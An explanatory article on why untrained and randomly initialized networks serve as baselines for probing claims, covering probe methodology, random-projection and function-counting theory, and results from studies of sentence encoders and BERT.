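# Untrained and randomly initialized networks as baselines for claims about concepts in neural networks

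## What does a concept probe measure, and what is it compared with?

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity can be used to predict some property of the input. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool under this name for image classification networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and compared it to a thermometer because it measures the network without changing it. According to Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, language researchers had begun training similar classifiers on word vectors the year before. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on classifiers for Google's language models, still includes the 2016 linear probe among its baselines.

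Alain and Bengio's first experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a small network with two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by two ordinary layers. They put a probe before and after nearly every operation in the network and trained each probe to identify the digit. They did this both before the network was trained, when its weights were random, and after. In the untrained network, the probes' error on test images fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the biggest drop at the first ReLU, a step that replaces every negative number with zero. After training, the error was lower at almost every layer. Alain and Bengio remarked that random projections were known to help with classification.

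Had they probed only the finished network, a 2% error halfway up would have looked like something the network had learned.

### How a probe gets its score

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, and passes the result on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Training adjusts the weights. Before probing a network, researchers freeze its weights so that training the probe does not change the network.

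*From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a study of emotion in large language models, contains a compact example. The labelled set consists of written descriptions, each with one of ten emotions as its label, and the researchers split it into a part for training the probe and a part for testing it. They run every description through the frozen model and keep the activations of layer 11, a vector *h*. A linear probe turns *h* into ten probabilities,

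softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where *W* is a table of weights, *b* a list of offsets, and softmax a function that rescales ten raw scores until they are positive and sum to one. Training the probe means finding the *W* and *b* that give the right emotions high probability on the training part. On the held-out part, the probe's answer was right 63.6% of the time. That took 320 training examples per emotion; with 80 per emotion the same layer of the same model scored 58.7%.

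A concept here is a property, such as an emotion, that people have named and for which labelled examples exist. It is decodable from a layer when a probe can predict it from that layer's activations on held-out examples.

A linear probe's score measures how nearly a flat boundary in activation space separates the classes, not how much information the layer holds about the concept. Alain and Bengio explain that each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below, so it can lose information about the image but never add any. For an input *X* and the activations *H*₁ and *H*₂ of two successive layers, *I*(*X*; *H*₂) ≤ *I*(*X*; *H*₁), where *I* is mutual information. The same holds for information about the label. Yet probes on deeper layers usually do better, because those layers present the information in a format that the probe can use more easily. Alain and Bengio illustrate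 this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person see the danger. A layer may make the classes easier to separate because of what it learned in training or because its architecture happens to have that effect.

Researchers make similar claims with three other tools. One is the concept vector, the direction in activation space that separates examples of a concept from other examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to distinguish, for example, photographs of striped objects from random photographs, then took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Thirty images of a concept could be enough.

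A dissection score measures the overlap between the image regions where a single unit of a vision network is most active and the regions people have labelled with a concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, divided the area they share with the label by the area covered by either or both, and counted the unit as a detector if the ratio exceeded 0.04.

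A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, a large dictionary and how to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary with 64 times as many entries as the activation vector has dimensions, and allowed 32 entries at a time.

### From "decodable" to "learned"

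A high probe score is usually taken to show that a concept can be decoded from the network, and therefore that the network has learned it. Belinkov gives the standard wording, that "the model has learned information relevant for the property", but notes that the score also depends on the probe and the probing dataset. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physical equations, argues that a high score shows that a concept is present, "but not that training put it there". In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) call the test too permissive. In their simulation, a linear probe recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network about a hundred units wide, just as it did from a trained one.

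Four things can produce a high score.

- **The input.** A description that contains the word "furious" gives its label away before any network has touched it.
- **The architecture.** Convolutions and ReLUs rearrange an image in ways that can help a linear classifier whatever the weights are, as on MNIST.
- **The training.** This is the source that the word "learned" refers to.
- **The probe with its labelled data.** A flexible probe can memorise, and a labelled set can contain giveaways that have little to do with the concept. The researcher's own choices count here too. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found that picking the best layer by its test score, where they should have used separate validation data, raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case.

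For some purposes, it does not matter whether training produced the signal that a probe reads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, note that someone who wants to be alerted to dangerous behaviour needs the signal to be present but need not know its mechanism. They also warn against concluding that a model uses information because a probe can decode it, since later layers may ignore that information. Whether the model uses the signal is a separate question from whether training produced it, and requires experiments that alter the activations.

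### What to compare the score with

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with. Five comparisons are in common use, listed here from least to most demanding.

| Comparison | What it consists of | What can still raise its score | What may explain the trained network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Always guess the commonest label | Label frequencies only | All four sources |
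| Random labels | Same activations and probe, arbitrary labels | The probe's ability to memorise | Input, architecture, training, giveaways in the labelled set |
| Input baseline | Same kind of probe on the raw input or simple features of it, no network | Input, probe and labelled data | Architecture and training |
| Untrained network | Same architecture, fresh random weights | Input, architecture, probe and labelled data | Training |
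| Resampled network | Trained weights replaced by random draws with the same mean and variance | All of the above, plus the overall size of the trained weights | Training, apart from its effect on that size |

With ten equally common emotions, guessing scores 10%. The probe scores 63.6%, but almost any classifier that used the text would also score far above 10%.

Training a probe on random labels shows whether it can succeed by memorising. In the best-known version, from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), every word has a fixed arbitrary label. In the emotion study, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, so memorising cannot account for the result. But shuffling breaks the link between label and input, so it removes the contributions of input, architecture and training together and cannot separate them. In the physics networks of *PhysSAE*,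 for example, the concepts vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling destroys that smoothness, and every concept passed the test easily. *PhysSAE* therefore used untrained networks, five for each equation.

Of the five baselines, the input baseline often does the most to weaken a probe's result, and it takes almost no compute. *From Encoding to Generation* includes a classifier that sees only which words a description contains, weighted by how rare they are. It reached 54.6%, which is 44.6 points above chance, while the layer-11 probe was 53.6 points above chance. The probe could therefore have got most of its score from the words alone, though this doesn't show that it did. The remaining 9 points come from the architecture and the training together. An untrained network would help separate the two, but none of the study's four baselines is one.

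An input baseline is unfair if most of the input's information is discarded before probing. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a large network trained to classify photographs into 1,000 categories, the error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. But to keep the probes small, they had pooled each channel over the whole image, which at the input leaves only three numbers per photograph, one for each colour. No classifier could do much with those, so the 99% is very weak evidence about how well photographs can be classified from their raw pixels. The fall in error across the later blocks is still sound evidence about ResNet-50.

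An untrained network removes the training and keeps everything else: the inputs, the layer, the probe and the labels. The difference has a name of its own here:

gain from training = score on the trained network − score on the untrained network,

with the same procedure on both sides. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a brain-imaging study that found "activity" in a dead fish, treats this increment as the quantity of interest, because a comparison with guessing lumps together what the network computes and what was in the input already.

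One of its experiments shows how much the conclusion can depend on the baseline. The researchers probed BERT, a language model, for whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, then did the same with 100 copies that each had new random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random copies. The experiment is good evidence that better-than-chance accuracy does not show that training contributed anything. It is only weak evidence that training added nothing, because it used just 1,000 sentences and the trained model's lead grew in the later layers.

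Jeon and colleagues compared six models pretrained on EEG, electrical recordings from the scalp, with both an input baseline and untrained networks. They report that most papers on such models include neither control. For half of the models, an untrained version matched or beat the pretrained one at recognising sleep stages and emotions. None of the six beat a probe on band power, the strength of the signal in five frequency ranges, at recognising emotions or imagined movements.

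Their own model is the most instructive of the six. On one test of imagined movement, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, its output layer scored 0.507 and band power scored 0.741. An early stage of the network scored 0.708, but the untrained twin had the same early peak, so the peak is not evidence of learning. The gain from training also fluctuated as training continued. It was 0.127 on recordings of Alzheimer's patients after 25,000 steps, but by 40,000 steps the gains on four benchmarks were 0.036, −0.034, 0.000 and −0.034, where a negative gain means the probe did better with random weights. These figures come from a development log, and the Alzheimer's test set has four people, so differences of a few hundredths are not very reliable.

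The order of the table is not a strict ranking, because random layers can make information in the input harder for a probe to read. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a probe that predicts the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45% of the variation when it used a language model's embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each piece of text before the first layer. It explained about 38% after those vectors had passed through layers with random weights. A probe can therefore do better on a trained network than on an untrained one, yet no better than on the embeddings alone, which is a reason to compare with both.

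The resampled network controls for the size of the weights. Training changes their size as well as their pattern, and size alone can affect how activations grow from layer to layer. Heap and colleagues therefore replaced each trained weight matrix with draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. They made one version with new random embeddings and another that kept the trained ones. The version with trained embeddings is the harder baseline to beat, but it includes whatever training stored in the embeddings, so the difference between it and the trained network measures only what the trained later layers add.

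## Why can concepts be read from a network that has learned nothing?

An untrained network has not learned any concepts, but it can pass on information from the input in a form that a linear probe can use. Random weighted sums lose little of that information. Nonlinear functions such as the ReLU then turn the sums into many new features, and a probe trained on enough labelled examples can often find a combination of them that predicts the concept. Most of the mathematics behind this predates deep learning.

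### Random projections roughly preserve distances

A layer with random weights and no nonlinear step computes random weighted sums of its input, which mathematicians call a random projection. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved that such a projection roughly preserves the distances between points. According to Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, they needed the result only as a step towards a theorem about extending functions. Take *n* points with any number of coordinates, and choose an acceptable error ε. A suitably scaled random projection *f* to a number of dimensions proportional to ln(*n*)/ε² will, with high probability, satisfy

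(1 − ε)‖*u* − *v*‖² ≤ ‖*f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖*u* − *v*‖²

for every pair of points *u* and *v*. The number of coordinates in the input plays no part in this, and the weights can be drawn before anyone has seen the data.

Dasgupta and Gupta (2002), in *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss*, give an explicit formula for the width, 4 ln *n* / (ε²/2 − ε³/3). For 1,000 images and an error of 20%, the width is 1,595 dimensions. A suitable projection exists at this width, but a single random draw might not produce one. By the same calculation, doubling the width reduces the chance of a bad draw to below one in a million, regardless of how many pixels each image has.

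A linear probe computes a dot product *w*·*x* rather than a distance. Freksen shows that the projection also approximately preserves dot products, with an error of at most ε‖*w*‖‖*x*‖. If a probe can read a concept from the input by a margin larger than this error, a probe can still read it after the projection.

A random projection is more likely to keep two classes apart when the gap between them is large relative to the spread of the points. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2012) shows this with four points. Two of them, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), belong to one class, and the other two, (−1, −1) and (1, −1), belong to the other. Projecting them onto a line in a random direction keeps the classes apart half the time. If the horizontal coordinates change to −10 and 10, the vertical gap between the classes stays the same, but a random line keeps them apart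 only about 6% of the time.

The gap between the classes has to be large relative to the length of the vectors. Shi and colleagues measure this with the normalised margin γ, the smallest |*u*·*x*| / (‖*u*‖‖*x*‖) over all examples, where *u* is the direction perpendicular to a boundary that separates the classes. Their theorem guarantees a 95% chance that 1,000 examples stay separable with about 1,350 random projections if γ is 0.5, or about 21,300 if γ is 0.1. These are upper bounds, so fewer may be enough in practice.

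A linear probe can read a concept from a random projection only if a linear probe could already read it from the raw input. A probe *v* on the projected input *Rx* computes *v*·*Rx*, which equals (*R*ᵀ*v*)·*x*, a linear probe on the raw input. A random network therefore needs its nonlinear steps to do better than the raw input. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) tested random projections on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs. A linear classifier did about as well on the projections as on the pixels themselves, and adding more projections did not help.

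### A worked example: exactly one of two

Consider the concept "exactly one of two binary inputs is on", which logicians call exclusive or. No linear probe can read it from the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂. Any linear score *s* = *ax*₁ + *bx*₂ + *c* satisfies

*s*(0,0) + *s*(1,1) = *s*(1,0) + *s*(0,1),

because both sides equal *a* + *b* + 2*c*. A working probe would need a negative score for both inputs on the left and a positive score for both on the right, which is impossible.

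Now suppose a random draw gives three rectified units:

- A = ReLU(0.8*x*₁ − 1.1*x*₂ + 0.2)
- B = ReLU(−0.6*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ + 0.1)
- C = ReLU(0.5*x*₁ + 0.7*x*₂ + 0.4)

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | A | B | C | A + B | Exactly one on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | no |
| 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | no |

The linear rule "A + B is greater than 0.7" gets all four cases right because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. Without the ReLU, A + B would be 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and no threshold would separate the cases.

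Unit C doesn't help the probe because its sum is positive for all four inputs, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and C remains a linear function of the inputs. A random draw can consist entirely of such units, but this becomes less likely as the layer gets wider. The weights of A and B were drawn without regard to exclusive or. The probe learned the concept from the four labels, by learning to add A to B and ignore C.

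### How many labellings can a probe fit?

The information theorist Thomas Cover is the usual reference for the general count, which he published in 1965. Suppose *N* points in *d* dimensions are in general position, meaning that any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2ᴺ ways to divide them into two classes. The number of these that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

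*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 [ (*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1) ].

A probe with an offset, like the −0.7 above, counts as having one more dimension.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. For some labellings of the first *N* points, a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point. A tiny shift then puts the new point on either side, so each of these labellings produces two. Every other separable labelling produces one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are *C*(*N*, *d*−1) labellings of the first kind, and

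*C*(*N*+1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d*−1).

Repeated use of this rule gives the sum.

If *N* is no greater than *d*, the sum includes all the binomial coefficients of *N*−1. They add up to 2ᴺ⁻¹, so *C*(*N*, *d*) = 2ᴺ, and the probe can fit every possible labelling, even meaningless ones. If *N* = 2*d*, the sum includes the first *d* of 2*d* coefficients, which by symmetry add up to half the total, so the probe can fit exactly half of all labellings. In high dimensions, this fraction falls abruptly around *N* = 2*d*. With 1,000 dimensions, a probe can fit almost every labelling of 1,800 points but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 points. In an earlier report with the same count, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) therefore put the capacity of such a classifier at two random patterns per adjustable weight.

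The exclusive-or example fits the formula. Two inputs and an offset make three dimensions, for which the formula gives *C*(4, 3) = 14 possible labellings of four points, out of 16. The missing two are exclusive or and its opposite. The three random units and an offset make four dimensions, so all 16 labellings are possible.

So a probe on a wide untrained layer can fit labels that no probe could fit on the input. But the effect is usually smaller than the number of units would imply, because real activations are seldom in general position. If a layer computes 4,000 linear sums of ten inputs, its activations span only ten dimensions. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to such cases. If the activation vectors span *r* dimensions, and *s* is the largest number for which every set of *s* vectors is linearly independent,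 then the number of separable labellings lies between *C*(*N*, *s*) and *C*(*N*, *r*), whatever the width of the layer.

### From fitting the examples to predicting new ones

Cover's count applies only to the examples the probe trains on. Extra dimensions can make the probe less accurate on held-out examples. Suppose the probe in the worked example was trained on only the first three rows of the table. "A + B is greater than 0.7" fits them, and so does "C is greater than 0.7", but on the fourth input the first rule gives "no" and the second gives "yes". On the raw inputs, every line that fits the first three rows gives the same answer on the fourth, "yes", although that answer is wrong.

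Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two boundaries fit the training set perfectly but classify that point differently. For a randomly chosen separable labelling, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is *C*(*N*, *d*−1)/*C*(*N*, *d*). As Häberle and Bölcskei set out, in the limit of many dimensions this probability equals 1 for *N* up to 2*d* and 1/(*N*/*d* − 1) for larger *N*. With 1,000 dimensions, half of all new points would be ambiguous after 3,000 training examples, and a tenth after 11,000.

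These figures apply to random labels, so probing for real categories at the sizes that researchers use is less hopeless than the figures alone suggest. Cover set aside two things that help in practice: members of a real category tend to bunch together, and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap between classes.

Kernels explain how bunching helps. A kernel *k*(*x*, *y*) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht wanted to speed up classifiers based on kernels, and they designed random features whose dot products approximate a kernel of the user's choice. One such set consists of *D* random waves,

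*h*ⱼ(*x*) = √(2/*D*) cos(*w*ⱼ·*x* + *b*ⱼ),

where each *b*ⱼ is a random angle and the entries of *w*ⱼ come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The product of two cosines is half the cosine of the difference of their angles plus half the cosine of the sum. The second part averages out over the random angles *b*ⱼ. What remains, as *D* grows, is

*h*(*x*)·*h*(*y*) → exp(−σ²‖*x* − *y*‖²/2).

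With σ = 1, two inputs at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two at distance 3 have a similarity of 0.01.

A probe on such features learns a weight vector *v*. Any part of *v* that is perpendicular to all the training activations makes no difference to the fit, so *v* might as well be a weighted sum of those activations, Σ*a*ᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ). The probe's score for a new input *x* is then

*v*·*h*(*x*) = Σ*a*ᵢ *h*(*x*ᵢ)·*h*(*x*) ≈ Σ*a*ᵢ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*).

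The probe learns the concept from the labelled examples, using the random layer to measure how similar inputs are. The labelled examples most similar to a new input have the most influence on its prediction, so the probe also works on held-out examples if similar inputs usually share a label. With enough random features and labels, a linear probe can approximate any target that varies smoothly enough for the kernel.

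An untrained neural network's architecture determines its measure of similarity between inputs. Amid and colleagues define an architecture's kernel as the product of the network's outputs for two inputs, averaged over random draws of the weights. To approximate it on CIFAR, they drew 3,072 random networks with one output each, matching the number of pixel values in an image, and trained a linear classifier on the outputs. For every nonlinear architecture they tried, this classifier did better than one trained on raw pixels, and it improved as they added more random networks.

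Architecture made a clear difference. A small convolutional network did best, and larger ones did worse. Adding layers to a fully connected network did not help, but widening it helped a little. Sigmoid units, which squash each sum to between 0 and 1, did worse than ReLU-like units in all three architectures tested.

The experiment somewhat overstates how useful random features are. Amid and colleagues used a separate network for each feature because the outputs of a single random network are correlated. A probe on one untrained network of the same width would have fewer independent features.

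### Earlier uses of random layers

Engineers relied on these facts long before anyone used untrained networks as a baseline. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) traces the idea to perceptrons of the early 1960s whose first layer had fixed random weights.

Reservoir computing applies it to sequences. The engineer feeds the sequence into a fixed random system with feedback, the reservoir, and trains only a linear readout of its state. In an echo state network, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2001, the state *h* changes with each new input *e* as

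*h*ᵢ = (1 − α)*h*ᵢ₋₁ + α *g*(*We*ᵢ + *Uh*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*),

where *W*, *U* and *b* are random, *g* is typically a nonlinear function, and α sets how quickly the state changes. Usually the engineer scales *U* so that its largest eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. The influence of old inputs then fades, and the state depends on the recent history of the sequence instead of on where the system started. A linear readout can recover facts about that history although nothing in the reservoir has learned to store them. Wieting and Kiela used such networks to encode sentences.

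Jarrett and colleagues (2009) and Saxe and colleagues (2011) showed that convolutional networks with random weights can do well on images. By the time linear probes became popular, computer vision researchers already knew that random filters could score well.

### What the theorems leave open

Researchers cannot use any of this to predict how well a particular concept can be read from a particular untrained network. Kutluozen and colleagues' formal version of the random-features result guarantees that some width is enough, but it does not specify that width. It also assumes that the concept belongs to the family of functions that the kernel can represent.

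The number of labels a probe needs depends on how well the concept matches the kernel's measure of similarity. An extreme case is exclusive or extended to twenty inputs, where the concept is "an odd number of inputs are on". Flipping any single input changes the answer, so every example that differs from a new input in one place has the opposite label, and a probe that relies on such neighbours will be wrong. There are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a probe on generic random features may need labels for a large share of them.

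A probe can satisfy the theorem without detecting a rare concept, because the guarantee limits only the error averaged over all inputs. If a concept is present in one input out of 1,000, a probe that always answers "absent" has a mean squared error of only 0.001. Labels are also a problem, since a random sample of 1,000 inputs would contain about one positive example.

Concepts that depend on a small part of an image have small margins. If only a patch with 1% of the image's squared length carries information about a concept, the normalised margin is at most about 0.1, the square root of 0.01. At that margin, the guarantee for 1,000 examples took 21,300 random projections instead of 1,350. Convolution and pooling may do better than the general bound because they treat nearby pixels together, but the theorems give no reason to expect an untrained network to preserve a faint signal. A probe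 that easily reads such a concept from a trained network is therefore better evidence of learning than one that reads something large and obvious, though only a test on the untrained network can confirm it.

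## How well did untrained encoders do on grammar and sentence meaning?

Two studies from 2018 made the untrained network a familiar baseline in language research. Both tested sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a single vector or into one vector per word. Most encoders of the time were LSTMs, which process a sentence word by word and update an internal state at each step. Earlier studies had found that probes could recover a good deal of grammatical information from trained LSTMs. Probes could also recover much of it from untrained ones.

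### Ten properties of a sentence

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, devised ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 labelled training sentences from books. The tasks range from predicting a sentence's length to identifying the tense of its main verb. They trained encoders in seven ways, for example on translation and on natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Every encoder, trained or untrained, received the same pretrained word vectors as input, so only the encoder weights were random in the untrained versions.

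The table shows the per cent accuracy of the best of three architectures on seven of the tasks. This architecture has two LSTMs that read the sentence in opposite directions, and its sentence vector consists of each unit's highest value across the words. Most of the probes had a hidden layer, but linear probes scored nearly as well.

| Task | Average of the word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained on inference | Trained on English–French translation |
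|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words is present? | 91.6 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 58.3 |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 89.5 |
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 82.1 | 85.8 | 80.7 | 90.3 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.5 | 81.9 |
| Are two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.8 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 73.7 |
| Are two clauses in the wrong order? | 54.8 | 68.3 | 66.8 | 75.4 |
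| Is one word out of place? | 54.2 | 73.3 | 62.1 | 73.2 |

The untrained encoder beat the inference-trained encoder on all ten tasks, even though inference training gave the best results on practical tasks such as judging sentiment. The untrained encoder also beat every trained version at identifying which word a sentence contained. Training had made individual words harder to recover, and an encoder trained to reproduce its input sentence scored only 17.5%. But a plain average of the word vectors did better than any of the LSTMs, so the random LSTM contributed nothing on this task.

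Averaging also did well on tense, because the verbs in a sentence usually share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. An untrained encoder that keeps the word vectors mostly intact will score well on a task like this, so training can improve the score only a little.

The gain from training also depended on the architecture. An untrained convolutional encoder scored 47.5% on the sequence of main phrases, while the untrained LSTM scored 71.8%. Training on translation raised the convolutional encoder's score by about 30 points, to 77.6%, and the LSTM's by about 10 points, to 81.9%.

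The strangest result is in the last row of the table. For this task, Conneau and colleagues altered half of the sentences by replacing a noun or verb with another that formed equally common word pairs with its neighbours. Spotting the replacement should take some grasp of meaning, yet the untrained encoder scored 73.3%, as high as the translation encoder. Conneau and colleagues concluded that the architecture "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations", but acknowledged that the errors were hard to interpret. On a sample of sentences that people had also judged, the probe marked 83% as altered, although only 52% were.

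Wieting and Kiela could not reproduce the odd-word result. Their random LSTM scored 49.7%, which is chance. They had found a fault in the way some encoders handled padding, the zeros that fill out shorter sentences when a program processes several at once. If the program includes the padding when it takes the maximum, any unit whose values are all negative gets a zero instead. In a set of product reviews, this changed the vectors of 59% of the sentences, and 82% of those were positive reviews, so the padding partly revealed the label. This fault is a more believable explanation than a random network that detects odd words, although Wieting and Kiela demonstrated it only on other tasks and also used different word vectors. The 70.6% for detecting swapped neighbouring words is doubtful for the same reason, since their random LSTM scored only 55.2%.

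### How many labels does the probe get?

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*, used a stricter baseline: an untrained LSTM whose word vectors were also random, so no part of it had been trained on language. They compared it with LSTMs trained on four objectives: predicting the next word (language modelling), translating into German, predicting the next sentence (skip-thought) and reproducing the input (autoencoding). The training text for all four came from the same sources. It ranged from 1 million to 5 million sentences for translation and from 1 million to 63 million for the others.

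Zhang and Bowman probed for 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 supertags in about 50,000 newspaper sentences. A supertag specifies how a word combines with its neighbours, for example that a verb takes an object on its right. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. As an input baseline, they gave each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training set.

They then repeated everything with 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences. The figures below are percentage accuracies for the first LSTM layer of the better of two untrained networks, and for the best trained network.

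| Task | Share of labels used | Commonest tag for each word | Untrained | Best trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 | 3.2 |
| | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 21.9 |

The best trained network was a language model in every row. With all the labels, the untrained network came close to the language model and beat all the autoencoders. With 1% of the labels, at most about 500 sentences, it did worse than the word-by-word guess. Only the probe's training set differed between the two cases. The full-set results alone would make it seem that training the network hardly matters for parts of speech.

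Zhang and Bowman attribute these results to the probe memorising. For example, "run" is usually a noun after "the" and a verb after "they". In an untrained LSTM, the state at "run" is a random mixture of "run" and the words before it, and different mixtures give different vectors. With enough examples, a probe can learn which tag goes with which combination of words, even if the network has no general representation of nouns or verbs. With few examples, many combinations in the test will be new to the probe. Random word vectors make new combinations harder to tag, because "walked" is then no more similar to "jumped" than to "table", so learning the tag for "walked" doesn't help the probe tag "jumped".

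To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the LSTM's state, choosing from about 1,000 moderately common words. Probes on the untrained networks did better than probes on any of the trained ones, so the untrained state contains the information a memorising probe would need. This doesn't prove that the tagging probes used that information. But knowing the neighbouring words can't be the whole explanation for the trained networks' lead in tagging, because the untrained networks should then have done better.

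Earlier researchers had found that the first layer of translation models was better than the second for predicting parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in networks with random weights. Adding layers to a random LSTM spread its information over more distant words, so at least part of the difference between layers comes from the architecture.

Neither end of the table gives the true gain from training. With a large labelled set, the probe can learn part of the task itself, and that learning may be mistaken for the network's, while a small set may leave the probe unable to find information that the network contains. Reporting scores at several sizes is more informative. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) address a related problem by using a small pilot study to estimate how many labelled examples researchers need to tell two probing set-ups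 apart reliably.

*Perturbed Masking* (2020) uses neither labels nor a probe. It measures how much hiding one word changes BERT's representation of another, and builds a tree of grammatical dependencies from the results. With random weights, it linked 16.9% of words to the right partner in one test collection and 10.2% in another, compared with 58.6% and 41.7% with trained weights. Without labels to learn from, very little grammar could be recovered from the untrained network. But the trained BERT did not do much better than a rule that links every word to the next one. Much of what it had learned about dependencies was therefore simple and local.

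Some researchers use the untrained network to judge the probe instead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that an ideal probe should have low accuracy on a randomly reset GPT-2, because the purpose of probing is to find what the model acquired in training. This is reasonable if the probe also does well on the trained model, since a probe that is bad at extracting information from any network would also have low accuracy on the reset one. Control tasks with arbitrary labels more directly test the probe's capacity to memorise.

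### Random encoders on top of trained words

In contrast to Zhang and Bowman, Wieting and Kiela kept pretrained word vectors and tested how well a sentence encoder could do without training. They tried a random projection of each word vector, a random LSTM, and an echo state network, which is used in reservoir computing. Each encoder produced sentence vectors of 4,096 numbers, which a linear classifier used for ten practical tasks, including sentiment, question types and paraphrase.

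InferSent, an LSTM encoder trained on about a million labelled sentence pairs, beat the random encoders by 1.7 points on average. This slightly understates the effect of training, because the comparison uses the best random encoder for each task. SkipThought, an encoder that took about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the random encoders on average, though it used older word vectors.

Earlier comparisons overstated the value of training, partly because the vectors differed in size. The usual baseline, an average of word vectors, had 300 numbers, while InferSent's vectors had 4,096. A classifier has more weights to adjust on a longer vector, and by Cover's theorem it can separate more labellings of the data. On the task of identifying a question's type, the 300-number average scored 81.5%, the random projection to 4,096 numbers scored 88.8%, and InferSent scored 90.8%. Matching the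 dimensions therefore cut InferSent's lead from 9.3 points to 2.0. A projection alone cannot help a linear classifier, so the improvement over the average presumably came from nonlinear steps such as taking the maximum over the words.

With 24,576 numbers, the echo state network reached 92.2% on question types. Projecting InferSent's vectors to the same size did not improve them.

Wieting and Kiela also ran Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks, and training helped on some of them. The untrained echo state network and the trained InferSent were about equally accurate at identifying the tense of the main verb (86.6% and 86.8%). SkipThought, which is also trained, did better than the random encoders where word order matters. It scored 69.4% at detecting whether adjacent words had been swapped, compared with 62.9% for the echo state network and 49.8% for the random projection, which ignores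 word order.

The random encoders' scores depended heavily on word vectors trained on huge amounts of text. When Wieting and Kiela replaced these vectors with random ones, scores fell by 5.4 points on average, about three times InferSent's lead. Their main comparison, like Conneau and colleagues', therefore measures the effect of training the encoder, not what a network can do without any training.

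The same distinction matters in transformers, the architecture behind BERT and later language models. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) looks for small parts of a transformer that reproduce the simplest kind of language model, which predicts the next word from the current word alone. The search succeeded in trained models but failed in random ones. It also succeeded, with a correlation of 0.986 in one model, when the researchers restored the trained input and output word vectors and left everything else random.

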